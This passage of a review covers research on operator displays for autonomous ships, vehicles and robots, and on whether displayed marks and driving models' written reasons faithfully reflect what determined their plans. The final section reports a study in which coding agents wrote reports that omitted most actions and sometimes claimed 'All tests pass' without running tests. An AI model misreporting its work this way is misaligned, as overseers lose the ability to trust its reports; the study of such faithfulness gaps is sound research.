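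The search experiments make this plausible but do not establish it. Their participants used a cue to find hidden things, whereas an operator can often see all the vessels already and has to compare them with the marks. An operator trained to look for missing rings might also search the unmarked parts of the screen more carefully than one whose display has no rings.

Some evidence suggests that selective marking need not harm hazard detection. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports two studies with remote operation of vehicles in mind. When the researchers coloured only certain types of object, people often perceived hazards as well as they did with a realistic view, and sometimes better. The result is encouraging when the likely hazards are pedestrians or vehicles and the designer has chosen to colour those types, but less so for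 a fallen load or an animal outside the chosen types, which would be closer to Yeh's unexpected targets.

*Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) examined how the demands of reading AR text affect what drivers detect on real roads. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something visible because attention is on something else. Participants drove a real car, read AR text messages and identified things on the road ahead. Researchers could use the same method to study object marks by replacing the text with boxes around objects, leaving some objects unmarked, and counting how many of the unmarked ones drivers noticed.

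### Passengers who see what the car has detected

Most work on showing detected objects in automated cars has measured opinions. In their other 2021 experiment, Colley and colleagues coloured a real recording from Ulm using the output of a working detection model, including its mistakes. The colours flickered when the model was unsure, and the researchers kept the flicker because it showed how well the car could recognise things. Forty-one people watched the ride with and without the colours.

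Participants rated their situation awareness higher with the colours (21.0 against 16.6), but their average trust rating hardly changed (3.32 against 3.31). They also rated the car's recognition abilities higher with the colours, even though the colours exposed its errors. One participant, however, said the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works", and admitted to having trusted the car too much without it. The designers had hoped for this response, but the average ratings suggest that others saw the colours mainly as a sign of competence.

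What the display shows may not matter much to people's trust. Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, tested four designs in virtual reality with 20 people. All four raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, with hardly any significant differences between them. The experiment was too small to rule out modest differences. Still, if four different displays raise trust by similar amounts, the increase is poor evidence that people have learned anything specific about the car's abilities.

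More information can also lower people's opinion of the car. In a 2022 experiment with 216 people, Colley and colleagues showed or hid the detected objects, the predicted movements of others and the car's planned path, with each participant seeing one of the eight combinations. Participants who saw the planned path reported lower trust than those who did not (3.11 against 3.54 out of 5). Those who saw the predictions thought that the car recognised fewer pedestrians, although the car and the ride were the same for everyone. The researchers conclude that participants who disliked a visualisation also marked down the car. Despite the size of the study, the effect on trust is not fully settled. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of this kind as finding that the planned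 path increased trust, which contradicts the 2022 figures.

None of these three papers tested whether people made better decisions. Participants watched a ride and filled in questionnaires, but did not have to stop the car when it missed something. The awareness scores were self-ratings, so they measure only how aware people felt. A trust questionnaire also can't show whether people's trust was well calibrated.

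### Identifying vessels with an imperfect aid

Military researchers have more often counted right and wrong decisions. A combat identification aid advises its user whether a person, vehicle or vessel is friendly or hostile. The object already has a mark, and the user must judge whether the label is right. Here "target" has its military meaning of something that may be attacked.

*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, Chan's 2017 master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, reviews earlier work on decision aids. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found in 2009 that telling people how reliable an aid was helped them trust it appropriately and perform better. In 2014, Helldin compared three conditions in a target classification task: no aid, an aid that proposed a classification, and an aid that also gave its reasoning. Performance improved with each addition,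 but decisions took longer and workload rose. The display with reasoning also showed much more information than the others, so the delay may have come from having more to read rather than from seeing the aid's reasoning.

Chan's own experiment measured separately how often people accepted the software's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The participants were 27 civilian staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group with little or no experience of the task. They classified vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect, with advice from software that used the camera, radar and electronic sensor of an unmanned aircraft. They could also see their own ship's radar and the identity data that vessels broadcast, neither of which the software had. Each person judged 20 vessels with each of three displays. The software was wrong about six of the 20, always because it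 lacked the ship's information.

The basic display coloured three attributes of each vessel: its appearance, its speed and course, and its electronic signals. Red meant a possible threat, green meant no threat, and yellow meant the software had no information. The yellow mark distinguishes attributes that were checked and found harmless from those that were not checked, and a separate mark for dismissed objects would do the same for whole vessels. A fuller display added the reasons in text, and the fullest also added projections.

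| Measure | Colours only | With reasons | With reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (right advice accepted) | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Correct rejections (wrong advice refused) | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| Agreement bias (c) | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Average time for a correct rejection | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |

Sensitivity is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and a negative agreement bias is a general tendency to accept advice. Both changed significantly, but the differences in correct rejections were not significant. Participants accepted right advice about 317 times out of 378 with the colours alone and 369 times with the fullest display. They rejected wrong advice 134 times out of 162 with the colours alone and 132 times with the fullest display. Sensitivity therefore rose because participants accepted more of the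 right advice. They caught no more of the errors, and each correct rejection took about seven seconds longer. They did not rate their overall workload higher.

Each person received only six wrong recommendations with each display, so the experiment could easily have missed a small change in correct rejections. Chan also notes that several earlier experiments on other tasks had found improvements both when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

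Chan suggests that people may want a stronger argument before they reject advice that comes with reasons. Another possible explanation is that whenever the software was wrong, the information that contradicted it was on other parts of the screen, in the ship's radar or the broadcast data. The added text could explain only what the software had worked out from the aircraft's sensors, so reading it did not help participants find the error. Similarly, the yellow mark could show that an attribute was unknown, but the panel had no mark for a source of information that the software never used.

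## Showing the plan, its reasons and its expected results

Marks on objects show the operator what the system has considered, but an operator who must accept or refuse a turn also needs to see the turn. The display could show just the next action, or the whole route. It could also show an alternative the system rejected, the reasons for the system's choice, the results it predicts and how uncertain those predictions are. Each item could help the operator notice a different error, as these invented examples from the cargo ship show.

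| Shown on the display | An error the operator could then notice |
|---|---|
| Next action | The ship is about to turn towards a vessel close by |
| Whole route | The first turn is safe, but a later leg crosses shallow water |
| Rejected alternative | Slowing down would clear the ferry with less disruption |
| Reasons | The ship is avoiding a yacht that has already gone |
| Predicted results | The ship will pass 200 metres from the ferry, which is too close |
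| Uncertainty | The plan depends on a guess about the tanker's speed |

The operator can notice any of these only by checking the display against something else, such as a chart, the radar picture or a message that the system never received. Most experiments have added several of these items at once, and many tested only whether people understood the plan.

### Drawing the whole route

If the display shows only the next action, the operator can't catch a mistake until the system is about to make it. Showing more of the plan, like the 18-minute track on the ship displays, gives the operator more warning but also more to check, and the later parts are the most likely to change.

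Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of drawing an unmanned ground vehicle's route in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, a US Army technical note. The Army's existing screen drew only a line between the start and the destination, so the crew could not tell whether the vehicle would go through narrow alleys or leave the city and drive around it. The new screen, which the researchers call a transparent route planner, drew the full path.

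Ten civilian staff of the Army's research laboratory completed 25 trials, alternating between the two screens. In each trial they drew the route they expected the vehicle to take. The researchers measured the error as the area between the drawn route and the real one, in squares three metres across. The average error was 6,866 squares with the simple line and 1,195, about a sixth as much, with the full path.

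The difference is large but unsurprising, because the new screen showed the route and participants only had to copy it. Perelman and colleagues attribute the remaining error to how accurately people draw. The more useful finding is how badly people predicted the route from the simple line, since an operator can object to an alley only if they know the vehicle will enter it. The researchers did not ask participants to judge whether a route was bad.

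### Putting another plan beside it

An operator who sees a route pass close to a suspected bomb may want to reject it, even though every other route might be worse. To show such trade-offs, Perelman and colleagues also built a comparison display. The route planner uses several maps of the same ground, and each map gives every square a penalty for one criterion, such as obstacles, radio jamming or explosives. The planner adds up the maps for the criteria the crew has chosen and finds the path with the lowest total penalty. The comparison display then scores that route on all the criteria, including any the crew did not choose.

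The researchers illustrate this with three routes, one planned for low fuel use, one for a good radio signal and one for avoiding bombs. All three use about the same amount of fuel. The route planned for fuel has the worst signal. The route planned to avoid bombs has about as good a signal as the one planned for signal, and is much safer from bombs than either of the others. An operator can see at once that planning for fuel saves almost no fuel, which would be hard to tell from three lines on a map.

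Putting fuel and bombs on one chart requires a common scale. In the latest version of the display, the height of a route on a given criterion is

height = (2 − *x*/*m*) + *k*

where *x* is the route's total cost on that criterion, *m* is the lowest total among the routes and *k* is the same for every route. The gap between two routes is therefore the difference in their costs as a share of the lowest cost. If two routes have jamming costs of 10 and 12, they appear 0.2 apart, with the cheaper one higher. This makes unlike criteria easy to compare but hides their absolute size, so twice a negligible risk looks just as bad as twice a serious one.

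Perelman and colleagues tested an earlier version with the same ten people. Participants saw one route at a time and had to work out which criterion the planner had used: ease of movement, jamming, explosives or all the threats together. They answered 44 questions with the map alone, then the same 44 with the comparison display. Scores improved by an average of 15.9 per cent, and nine of the ten people did better. The project had aimed to improve crews' understanding by at least 25 per cent. Practice may account for some of the gain, because everyone used the comparison display second, on questions they had already seen.

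Nobody in this test had to choose between routes, so it does not show whether seeing an alternative leads to better choices. Even if it does, the display scores every route from the same maps, so if a bomb is missing from the maps, all the routes that pass it will look safer than they are. Operators can spot a poor choice by comparing the routes, but the comparison will not show them that the system has missed an object.

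### Adding the reason

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested how seeing an agent's reasons affected a decision that participants could get wrong. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. When a map icon indicated possible trouble ahead, such as fog or heavy traffic, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour. The participant could accept it or keep the convoy on its original route.

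RoboLeader's recommendations were right 66 per cent of the time. Participants received messages from a commander saying whether the danger was real or had cleared, so they had enough information to refuse an unnecessary detour. But they also had to watch several camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation, which made it easy to accept a recommendation without checking it.

The researchers varied how much RoboLeader explained, and each participant saw only one version. The plainest version only recommended the detour. The next added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The fullest version also gave the age of the information, for example that the fog report was an hour old.

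In the first experiment, with data from 60 participants, the map showed possible dangers on the current route but nothing about the detour. Participants who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations and chose better routes overall than those who saw only the recommendation, without reporting a higher workload. This advantage disappeared when the display also showed the age of the information.

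The reason probably helped people by directing them to the right message. Someone who reads that the detour is meant to avoid fog can check whether the commander has said anything about fog. The report's age is harder to use. An hour-old report may be out of date, but participants couldn't know how long the fog would last. In this experiment, showing the age seems to have made people worse at catching outdated plans, although a designer might reasonably add it to help them do so. It might have worked better with guidance on how quickly each kind of report goes out of date.

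Participants made the best decisions when RoboLeader displayed a reason without its age. However, they reported more trust when it displayed no reason, or a reason with its age, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, which summarises the experiments. A designer who chose among the three versions by reported trust would therefore have rejected the reason alone.

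In the second experiment, the map also showed possible dangers on the detour, and giving the reason made little difference to how often people accepted wrong recommendations. When the age was added, people again performed worse and decided more quickly, which the researchers interpret as complacency. The worse performance fits less well with another possible explanation, that people decided quickly because the choice was easy.

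Participants also differed more from one another in the second experiment. Wright and colleagues had used a questionnaire to measure how prone each person was to complacency. People with high and low scores were equally likely to accept wrong recommendations when they saw no reasons. Low scorers did better than high scorers when reasons were shown, apparently because the reasons harmed high scorers' performance more than they helped anyone's. The difference could matter for choosing and training operators, but the researchers tested several traits, including spatial ability and working memory, so some differences could have appeared by chance.

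The experiments' results may differ because a reason helps most when the operator has little other information. Once people could see the dangers on both routes, they could judge the detour from the map. Wright and colleagues also suggest that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation. The two experiments used different participants, so the comparison between them is weaker than the comparisons within each. Still, it suggests that designers should consider showing operators what is known about both routes before adding text about why the system prefers one.

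### Adding expected results and uncertainty

The strongest evidence that a fuller display can help people catch errors comes from a mission-planning experiment. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a team of unmanned air, ground and water vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup.

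Each participant completed eight missions on each of three displays, which correspond to the three levels of the SAT model. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also gave predicted results and their uncertainty. On each display, the agent recommended the right plan in five missions and the wrong one in three. It was wrong when it lacked information that the participant had, such as an intelligence report or a change in the commander's intentions.

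Performance, trust and usability ratings all rose as the display showed more information, while workload and response time did not increase. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, report that participants accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones when the display gave reasons than when it gave only basic information. Both rates were highest with the fullest display.

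In Chan's vessel identification experiment, showing the software's reasons did not help people reject its wrong advice, although the software was wrong for the same kind of reason as in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Chan's plainest display was already fairly informative, and theirs may have left more room for improvement.

The backup plan may also explain the results. People may be more willing to refuse a plan when they have another ready, and comparing the two may make a weakness easier to see. But all three of Mercado and colleagues' displays included the backup, so their experiment does not show how much it contributed.

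In a second experiment, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), the research group separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Participants defended a base using a team of unmanned vehicles, with help from an agent. They performed better with the fuller displays, and their trust corresponded more closely to whether the agent was right. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

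Two accounts of what appears to be the same experiment describe its displays differently. In the 2020 paper, the plainest display was a map of the vehicles and their proposed routes, and the others added reasons and then uncertainty. In the 2017 account, the plainest display already included reasons, the next added predictions and the fullest added uncertainty. According to that account, participants accepted more right plans and refused more wrong ones with the fullest display than with the plainest, but there was no such clear difference between one display and the next. If its description of the displays is correct, the improvement could have come from the predictions, the uncertainty or both.

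People rated the display that produced the best decisions the least usable of the three, and the one with predictions but no uncertainty the most usable. An earlier paper on the interface, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016), similarly found that performance rose but usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which reports two studies of displays based on the SAT model, found that trust increased with transparency but did not increase further when the display included uncertainty.

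Lower ratings may be a reasonable response to useful information. An operator who learns that a plan depends on a guess has more work to do, and less reason to feel confident, than one who sees only a prediction. For example, if the display shows that the agent has assumed calm water, an operator who has just read a gale warning knows that the plan needs to be rechecked.

Showing uncertainty can only help with gaps that the system has identified. In the four-vessel example, the display might give the ferry's passing distance as 900 metres, plus or minus 100. If the sensors missed the fishing boat, that margin would stay the same, and an operator might take its narrowness as a sign that the whole turn is safe.

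### Following what a robot is doing

The experiments on the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that carries a squad's supplies, measured whether people could follow the robot's behaviour. Participants did not accept or refuse its plans. In the earlier experiment, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues divided 45 students equally among three displays. Every student watched the robot travel through six scenarios and answered questions about it along the way.

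The first display showed the robot's status, with red, yellow or green icons for its battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception. The second added red and green zones on the map to explain changes in those resources. For example, a red zone could mean rough terrain or possible enemy shelling. The third added the expected state of each resource at the end of the route and varied the opacity of uncertain zones to show how certain the information was.

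| Measure | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on which resources are now green | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Correct on why a resource had fallen | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before the task | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

The groups differed most on the question of why a resource had fallen, but this difference is the least informative. The status display did not show the reason, so the right answer for that group was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues decided that the question was unfair to that group and left it out of the main comparison. The group's low score does suggest that many people guessed at a reason. On the questions that all three groups could answer from their displays, follow-up tests found no significant differences between any two groups.

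Trust rose only in the group with status and reasons, and the evidence for this is weak. The change in trust differed across the three groups, but the result was barely statistically significant. Comparisons between pairs of groups found no significant differences, and a second trust questionnaire did not show the same pattern. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed real effects.

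In a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, every participant tried four versions of a redesigned display while watching for threats. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people understood the robot's reasons better and predicted its next actions better when the display showed projections as well as reasons, rather than reasons alone. They also trusted the robot most with that version. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve awareness further, and workload did not differ between the displays.

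Part of this improvement, like the improvement in drawing routes, is expected because people who can read a prediction on the screen will be better at answering questions about the future. The projections also helped people understand the robot's reasons, which is more surprising. Perhaps seeing where an action leads makes its purpose clearer. Neither squad-robot experiment tested whether greater understanding would help someone stop the robot from making a mistake.

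### One goal or several

A robot that helps a person do something has to work out what the person wants. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied this with a robot arm under shared autonomy, an arrangement in which a person and a robot steer together. The person moves a joystick, and the software estimates which object they want to pick up or where they want to put it. It then combines the two sets of commands:

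movement = (1 − α) × the person's command + α × the robot's command

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the software's confidence in its estimate. If α is 0.8, four-fifths of the movement comes from the robot's command. Mistakes made with high confidence are therefore the hardest to correct with the joystick, and the person may not know why the arm is resisting.

Belsare and colleagues kept a robot arm's control software the same and changed only what people saw or heard. A simple visual display put a box around the object the robot had picked as the goal. A fuller one put boxes around all the candidates and showed a confidence score for each. One spoken version named only the current goal, and another gave the confidence for each likely goal. Twenty-five people used all four, as well as the same arm without feedback and a version in which they did all the steering themselves.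 They used the arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a more cluttered table.

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time the robot correctly estimated the person's goal. They also reduced how often the robot switched goals, which the researchers used as a measure of corrections. The four did not differ significantly on either measure. Showing the single goal seems to have been enough, although 25 people are too few to rule out a small benefit from showing the rest.

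People's preferences depended more on the task. For the shelves, 52 per cent preferred the fuller visual display and 24 per cent the simple one, but for the cluttered table, 16 per cent preferred the fuller one and 48 per cent the simple one. Trust rose significantly only with the simple visual display on the cluttered table, where it averaged 5.52 out of 7, compared with 4.56 without feedback. One participant liked seeing the confidence numbers in the shelving task but did not look at them while sorting.

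The person in this experiment already knew the right answer, because the goal was their own. Someone reaching for a bottle can see that a box around a cup is wrong without knowing how the software chose it. The operator of the cargo ship can read "turn to starboard behind the ferry" just as easily but still not know whether the turn is right. Showing the goal alone works well when the robot has misunderstood what the person wants, but it is unlikely to be enough when the robot has understood the goal and chosen a bad way to reach it.

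### Which additions improved decisions

Only the two convoy experiments and the two mission-planning experiments scored people on whether they accepted right plans and refused wrong ones. Their results best support showing a short, specific reason that the operator can check. Showing such a reason reduced wrong acceptances in the first convoy experiment and improved both acceptance of right plans and refusal of wrong ones in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but it made little difference in the second convoy experiment. There is also some support for showing predicted results and uncertainty, but only when added to a display that already gave reasons. No experiment here shows how much either contributes by itself.

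The evidence for the other additions concerns understanding, trust or preference. Drawing the whole route helped people predict where a vehicle would go, and the comparison display helped them work out its priorities. Projections helped people follow the squad robot and increased their trust in it. People liked confidence scores for several goals in the simpler arm task, but the scores did not measurably improve coordination in either task. A drawn route still seems the obvious place to start, because a reason is hard to check without knowing what the system plans to do.

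Even the favourable results on decisions come from agents that were wrong about a third of the time or more. Those errors often reminded users to check each recommendation. An operator whose system is right 19 times in 20 would get far fewer reminders, and might stop reading the reasons long before the system proposed a bad plan.

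## Checking that the display is true to the system

An operator can check a displayed reason against the radar picture, but still has to assume that it was the system's real reason. A faithful display reports what determined the plan, even if the system was wrong about the world. If the cargo ship's software mistakes a buoy for a boat and turns away from it, a display that reads "avoiding boat" is faithful, and an operator who looks at the buoy can catch the error. If the display rings the ferry but the route calculation never used the ferry's position, the ring misleads the operator about what the system considered, even though the ferry is real.

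### Where the marks and reasons come from

A planner built from separate modules is the easiest to report on. One module produces a list of tracked objects, another uses the list to calculate a route, and the display can copy both. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) describes rule-based driving planners that also record the active constraints, the candidate routes, the safety checks, the scores and the final choice. Text generated from that record describes the calculation that produced the route.

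The display can still show the wrong objects if it takes its data from the wrong part of the system. If it draws rings around objects on the tracker's list, but a filter shortens that list before the planner receives it, the display will ring objects that the planner never used. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* also uses the text to train a driving model that writes its own reasons. That model may learn to write like the planner's record without following the same steps as the planner.

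Software trained end to end learns to turn camera images into a path, often without any list of objects that the planner must use. Designers then have to infer what the software considered from four main sources.

Attention maps show the weights that a transformer, a type of neural network, gives to pieces of its input when combining them. A display can highlight the objects with the largest weights. A large weight shows that the network used that piece at one step, but later steps may cancel its effect. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tested several attention methods against each object's actual effect on a car's driving in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. The methods missed some objects that affected the driving and flagged others that had little or no effect.

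Attribution scores estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the plan. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) ranks regions of the camera images by two criteria. The plan should stay close to the original if the software keeps only the selected regions, and it should change substantially if the software removes them. Either way, the software has to fill the removed regions with something, which may itself affect the plan.

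Some end-to-end systems have auxiliary detection outputs, which draw boxes around objects. The network may produce the boxes and the path from the same internal data without using the boxes to choose the path. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites studies of the ParaDrive system, in which plans depended on some modules' outputs more than others, and engineers could remove selected modules without making the driving worse. If a car can drive equally well without a module, the boxes from that module are weak evidence of what determined the car's plan.

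Finally, a language model may write its own account of the plan. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that such an account can be coherent but have no causal link to the decision. In the *DRIFT* (2026) system, the user can switch the language module off, or run it only at intervals, without affecting driving performance. Both options save computing time, but running the module at intervals means the commentary on the screen may be older than the plan beside it.

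### Removing an object and planning again

Engineers can test any of these sources by changing the scene and checking whether the plan changes. They could use the same scenes in which they plant errors to test operators. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the planner on a scene, and record the plan and the objects that the display marks.
2. Run it again several times without changing the scene. Many planners have a random element, and the repeats show how much the plan varies by itself.
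3. Remove one object and leave everything else as it was.
4. Run the planner on the edited scene the same number of times, and average the plans.
5. Measure how far the average plan has moved.
6. Put the object back and repeat the test with the next one.

For the fifth step, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, use the average distance between the old and new planned positions:

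change = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₜ) / *t*

where *d*₁ is the distance between the two positions at the first moment in the plan, *d*₂ the distance at the second, and *t* the number of moments. Engineers can then compare the result for each object with its mark.

| | Removing the object changes the plan | Removing the object doesn't change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | The test supports the mark | The mark may be false, or the system considered the object and would have chosen the same plan without it |
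| Unmarked | The display has left out an object that influenced the plan | The test gives no reason to add a mark |

An unmarked object with influence is a clear fault in the display. A marked object without influence is harder to judge.

The four-vessel example, with invented figures, shows both cases. The engineers compare the ship's planned positions after two, four and six minutes. When they rerun the planner on the same scene, the planned positions change by 10 metres on average.

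| Vessel removed | Ring on the display | Change after 2, 4 and 6 minutes | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Yes | 60, 240 and 600 m | 300 m |
| Tanker | Yes | 0, 30 and 90 m | 40 m |
| Yacht | Yes | 5, 10 and 15 m | 10 m |
| Fishing boat | No | 30, 90 and 180 m | 100 m |

The test supports the rings around the ferry and the tanker. Removing the yacht changes the plan no more than random variation does. But the planner may still have used the yacht to rule out a turn to port, and removing it would have no effect if a turn to starboard was better anyway. The engineers could check this by blocking the starboard side with another obstacle and removing the yacht again. The fishing boat has no ring, but removing it shifts the planned route by 100 metres, so the planner must have used data about the boat.

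Panda and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Alpamayo 1, Nvidia's driving model, which plans a path and writes a reason for it. They edited 210 street scenes to produce 3,062 images, each with one object removed. Removing a bus moved the path by an average of 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. These averages look sensible, but the results for single scenes often do not. In one scene, the path moved most when they removed an object that the detection software had labelled a tennis racket.

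*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) found a similar mixture in another planner, SparseDrive. Road users that could physically affect the car had, on average, 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as those that could not. But the most influential irrelevant road user in a scene typically shifted the plan about as much as an average relevant one. A display that marked only the objects a sensible driver would consider would look better, but it would hide the cases in which the planner reacted to the wrong thing.

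### Objects that hide each other's influence

Removing one object at a time fails when two objects each force the same turn. Suppose a second ferry is crossing beside the first. If either ferry is removed, the cargo ship still has to turn for the other, so the plan stays the same and neither ferry appears to matter. If both are removed, the ship keeps its course.

Engineers can find such cases by removing objects in pairs, but the number of tests grows quickly, from six with four vessels to 190 with twenty. Engineers can also remove every object except one ferry. If the ship still turns, that ferry is enough to cause the turn. The first of the two attribution criteria is based on this idea.

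Panda and colleagues suspect that objects often overlap in this way on real roads. For example, a person on a crossing and two red lights are each a reason for a car to stop. When the researchers repeated their test with three different random seeds, only about 6 per cent of objects kept the same influence rank within their scene. About 40 per cent of those in the top three stayed there. Overlapping influences could explain some of this instability, but so could random variation in the model's paths. In either case, a display that ranked objects from a single run would be unreliable.

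### Scenes unlike anything in training

A planner may also react to the edit rather than the missing object. If an engineer covers a car with a black rectangle, the planner receives an image unlike any it was trained on, and its path may change for that reason alone. Panda and colleagues reduced this risk by filling the gap with realistic background.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared three programs for removing objects from images. Five people rated the edited images. The best program, which could also remove shadows, reflections and glare, scored 4.61 out of 5, and the others scored 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers discarded edits that still showed traces of the object, such as one in which a vehicle was gone but the red glow of its tail lights remained.

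An image that looks realistic to people may still be unusual for a neural network. Even a flawless image can show an odd scene, such as a queue of cars waiting behind an empty stretch of road. Panda and colleagues made the input more unusual by blanking every camera except the front one and giving the model a single still image. They found that larger objects tended to have more influence. This may be because large vehicles matter more to the planner or because larger edits disturb the image more. Editing an equally large patch of empty road would help distinguish these explanations.

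Planners that take a list of objects avoid the image problem. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built *PlanT 2.0*, a driving model of this kind, partly so that researchers could add, move or delete objects directly. The *Attention Is Not Relevance* comparison used a car based on this model. A modular ship planner would allow the same test, although deleting an object from the list could still leave an unusual traffic situation.

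### Whether driving models act on their stated reasons

Written reasons need a separate test, because a model can name the right object and still choose its path for another reason. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several driving models on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving. The models received camera images and text giving the car's current motion, recent positions and route. Some learned to write their reasoning before the path, while others wrote only the path.

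On a three-second planning test, a model that wrote out its reasoning and one that did not both scored 92.6. A model with neither images nor reasoning scored 92.9. But a reasoning model scored only 54.6 without the text about the car's motion and route. When the researchers replaced the decision in a model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score hardly changed (92.4).

In a further test, the researchers mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, one model's path followed the mirrored movement while its written reasoning still gave the correct direction. An operator reading that text would have expected the car to go the other way.

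Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was already doing, so a model can score well by extending the car's recent motion. Reasoning might matter more when the car has to do something new. The study also used models that the researchers had trained for it.

Manalu and colleagues instead tested four published models without retraining them. They edited each model's written reason, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a rewording that kept the same meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the path ended on the side named in the unedited reason. They tested three of the models on the same set of recorded driving events.

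| Model | Effect of changing the stated decision | Effect of deleting the reason | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Under 1% | 71 of 155 |

The percentages are shares of the effect of blanking the cameras. The percentages for changed decisions come from the kind of edit that had the largest effect.

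AutoVLA's text usually named the direction the path took, but deleting the text affected the path more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed most when the researchers changed the decision in its text, but the direction it stated predicted the path no better than a coin toss. So whether the text matches the path and whether it influences the path are separate questions. Some of the Alpamayo mismatches may be less serious than they look, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

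A stated reason may also be true even if editing it changes nothing. The sight of a pedestrian could cause both the braking and the sentence about the pedestrian, through separate parts of the network. Removing the pedestrian from the image is therefore a better test of the stated reason than editing the sentence. When Manalu and colleagues removed the objects that the models had named, the new text no longer treated them as present, which is encouraging. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. The researchers give examples of this but do not report how often it happened.

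*Lost in Fog* (2026) found a closer link between explanation and path. It tested Alpamayo-R1 on input disturbed by effects such as fog and changes in lighting. The path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the model's explanation stayed the same, and by 21.8 metres when it changed. This does not show that the explanation affects the path, because a severe disturbance could alter both. Even so, a sudden change in the explanation might be a useful warning that the plan has become unreliable.

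Training may make a model's text match its actions more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found no conclusive link between the quality of a driving model's reasoning and the quality of its driving when people evaluated its explanations. After being rewarded for keeping its observations, reasoning and actions consistent, a model responded better to hazards in deliberately difficult scenes. But the paper acknowledges that a fully consistent model could still compute its actions in a way that bypasses the text.

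Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) instead gave the text a fixed role in *Seeing Is Not Steering*. A language model that can also process images lists facts about the scene, such as a red light and the distance to its stop line. Simple rules then reject any candidate path that conflicts with those facts. Each rejection therefore has a known cause that a display could report faithfully.

But the stated cause was often wrong. When the check changed the car's path, the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40 per cent of cases. The language model also missed about a third of the red lights in real images. A missed light causes no rejection, so the display would show no sign of it. The check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 on a set of difficult scenes. It scored 2.0 points higher than a control that changed the path in the same scenes without using any facts, but the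 95 per cent interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have contributed little.

### Reports that software agents write about their own work

Driving models give their written accounts along with the plan, but an autonomous system can also report on what it has done. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers gave work to coding agents, which are language-model programs that edit files and run commands. The surrounding software logged every action, and in many sessions the agent also wrote a plan beforehand and a report at the end.

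On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the logged actions. The figure is low partly because the median report made four claims, while the median session had 59 actions. A useful summary need not mention every file the agent opened. The researchers also asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

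Some reports contained claims that the log did not support. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. The frequency of such claims is unknown. The researchers used a language model to judge many of them, but drew no conclusion from its verdicts because it agreed with hand coding only 56 per cent of the time and was too lenient towards the agents.

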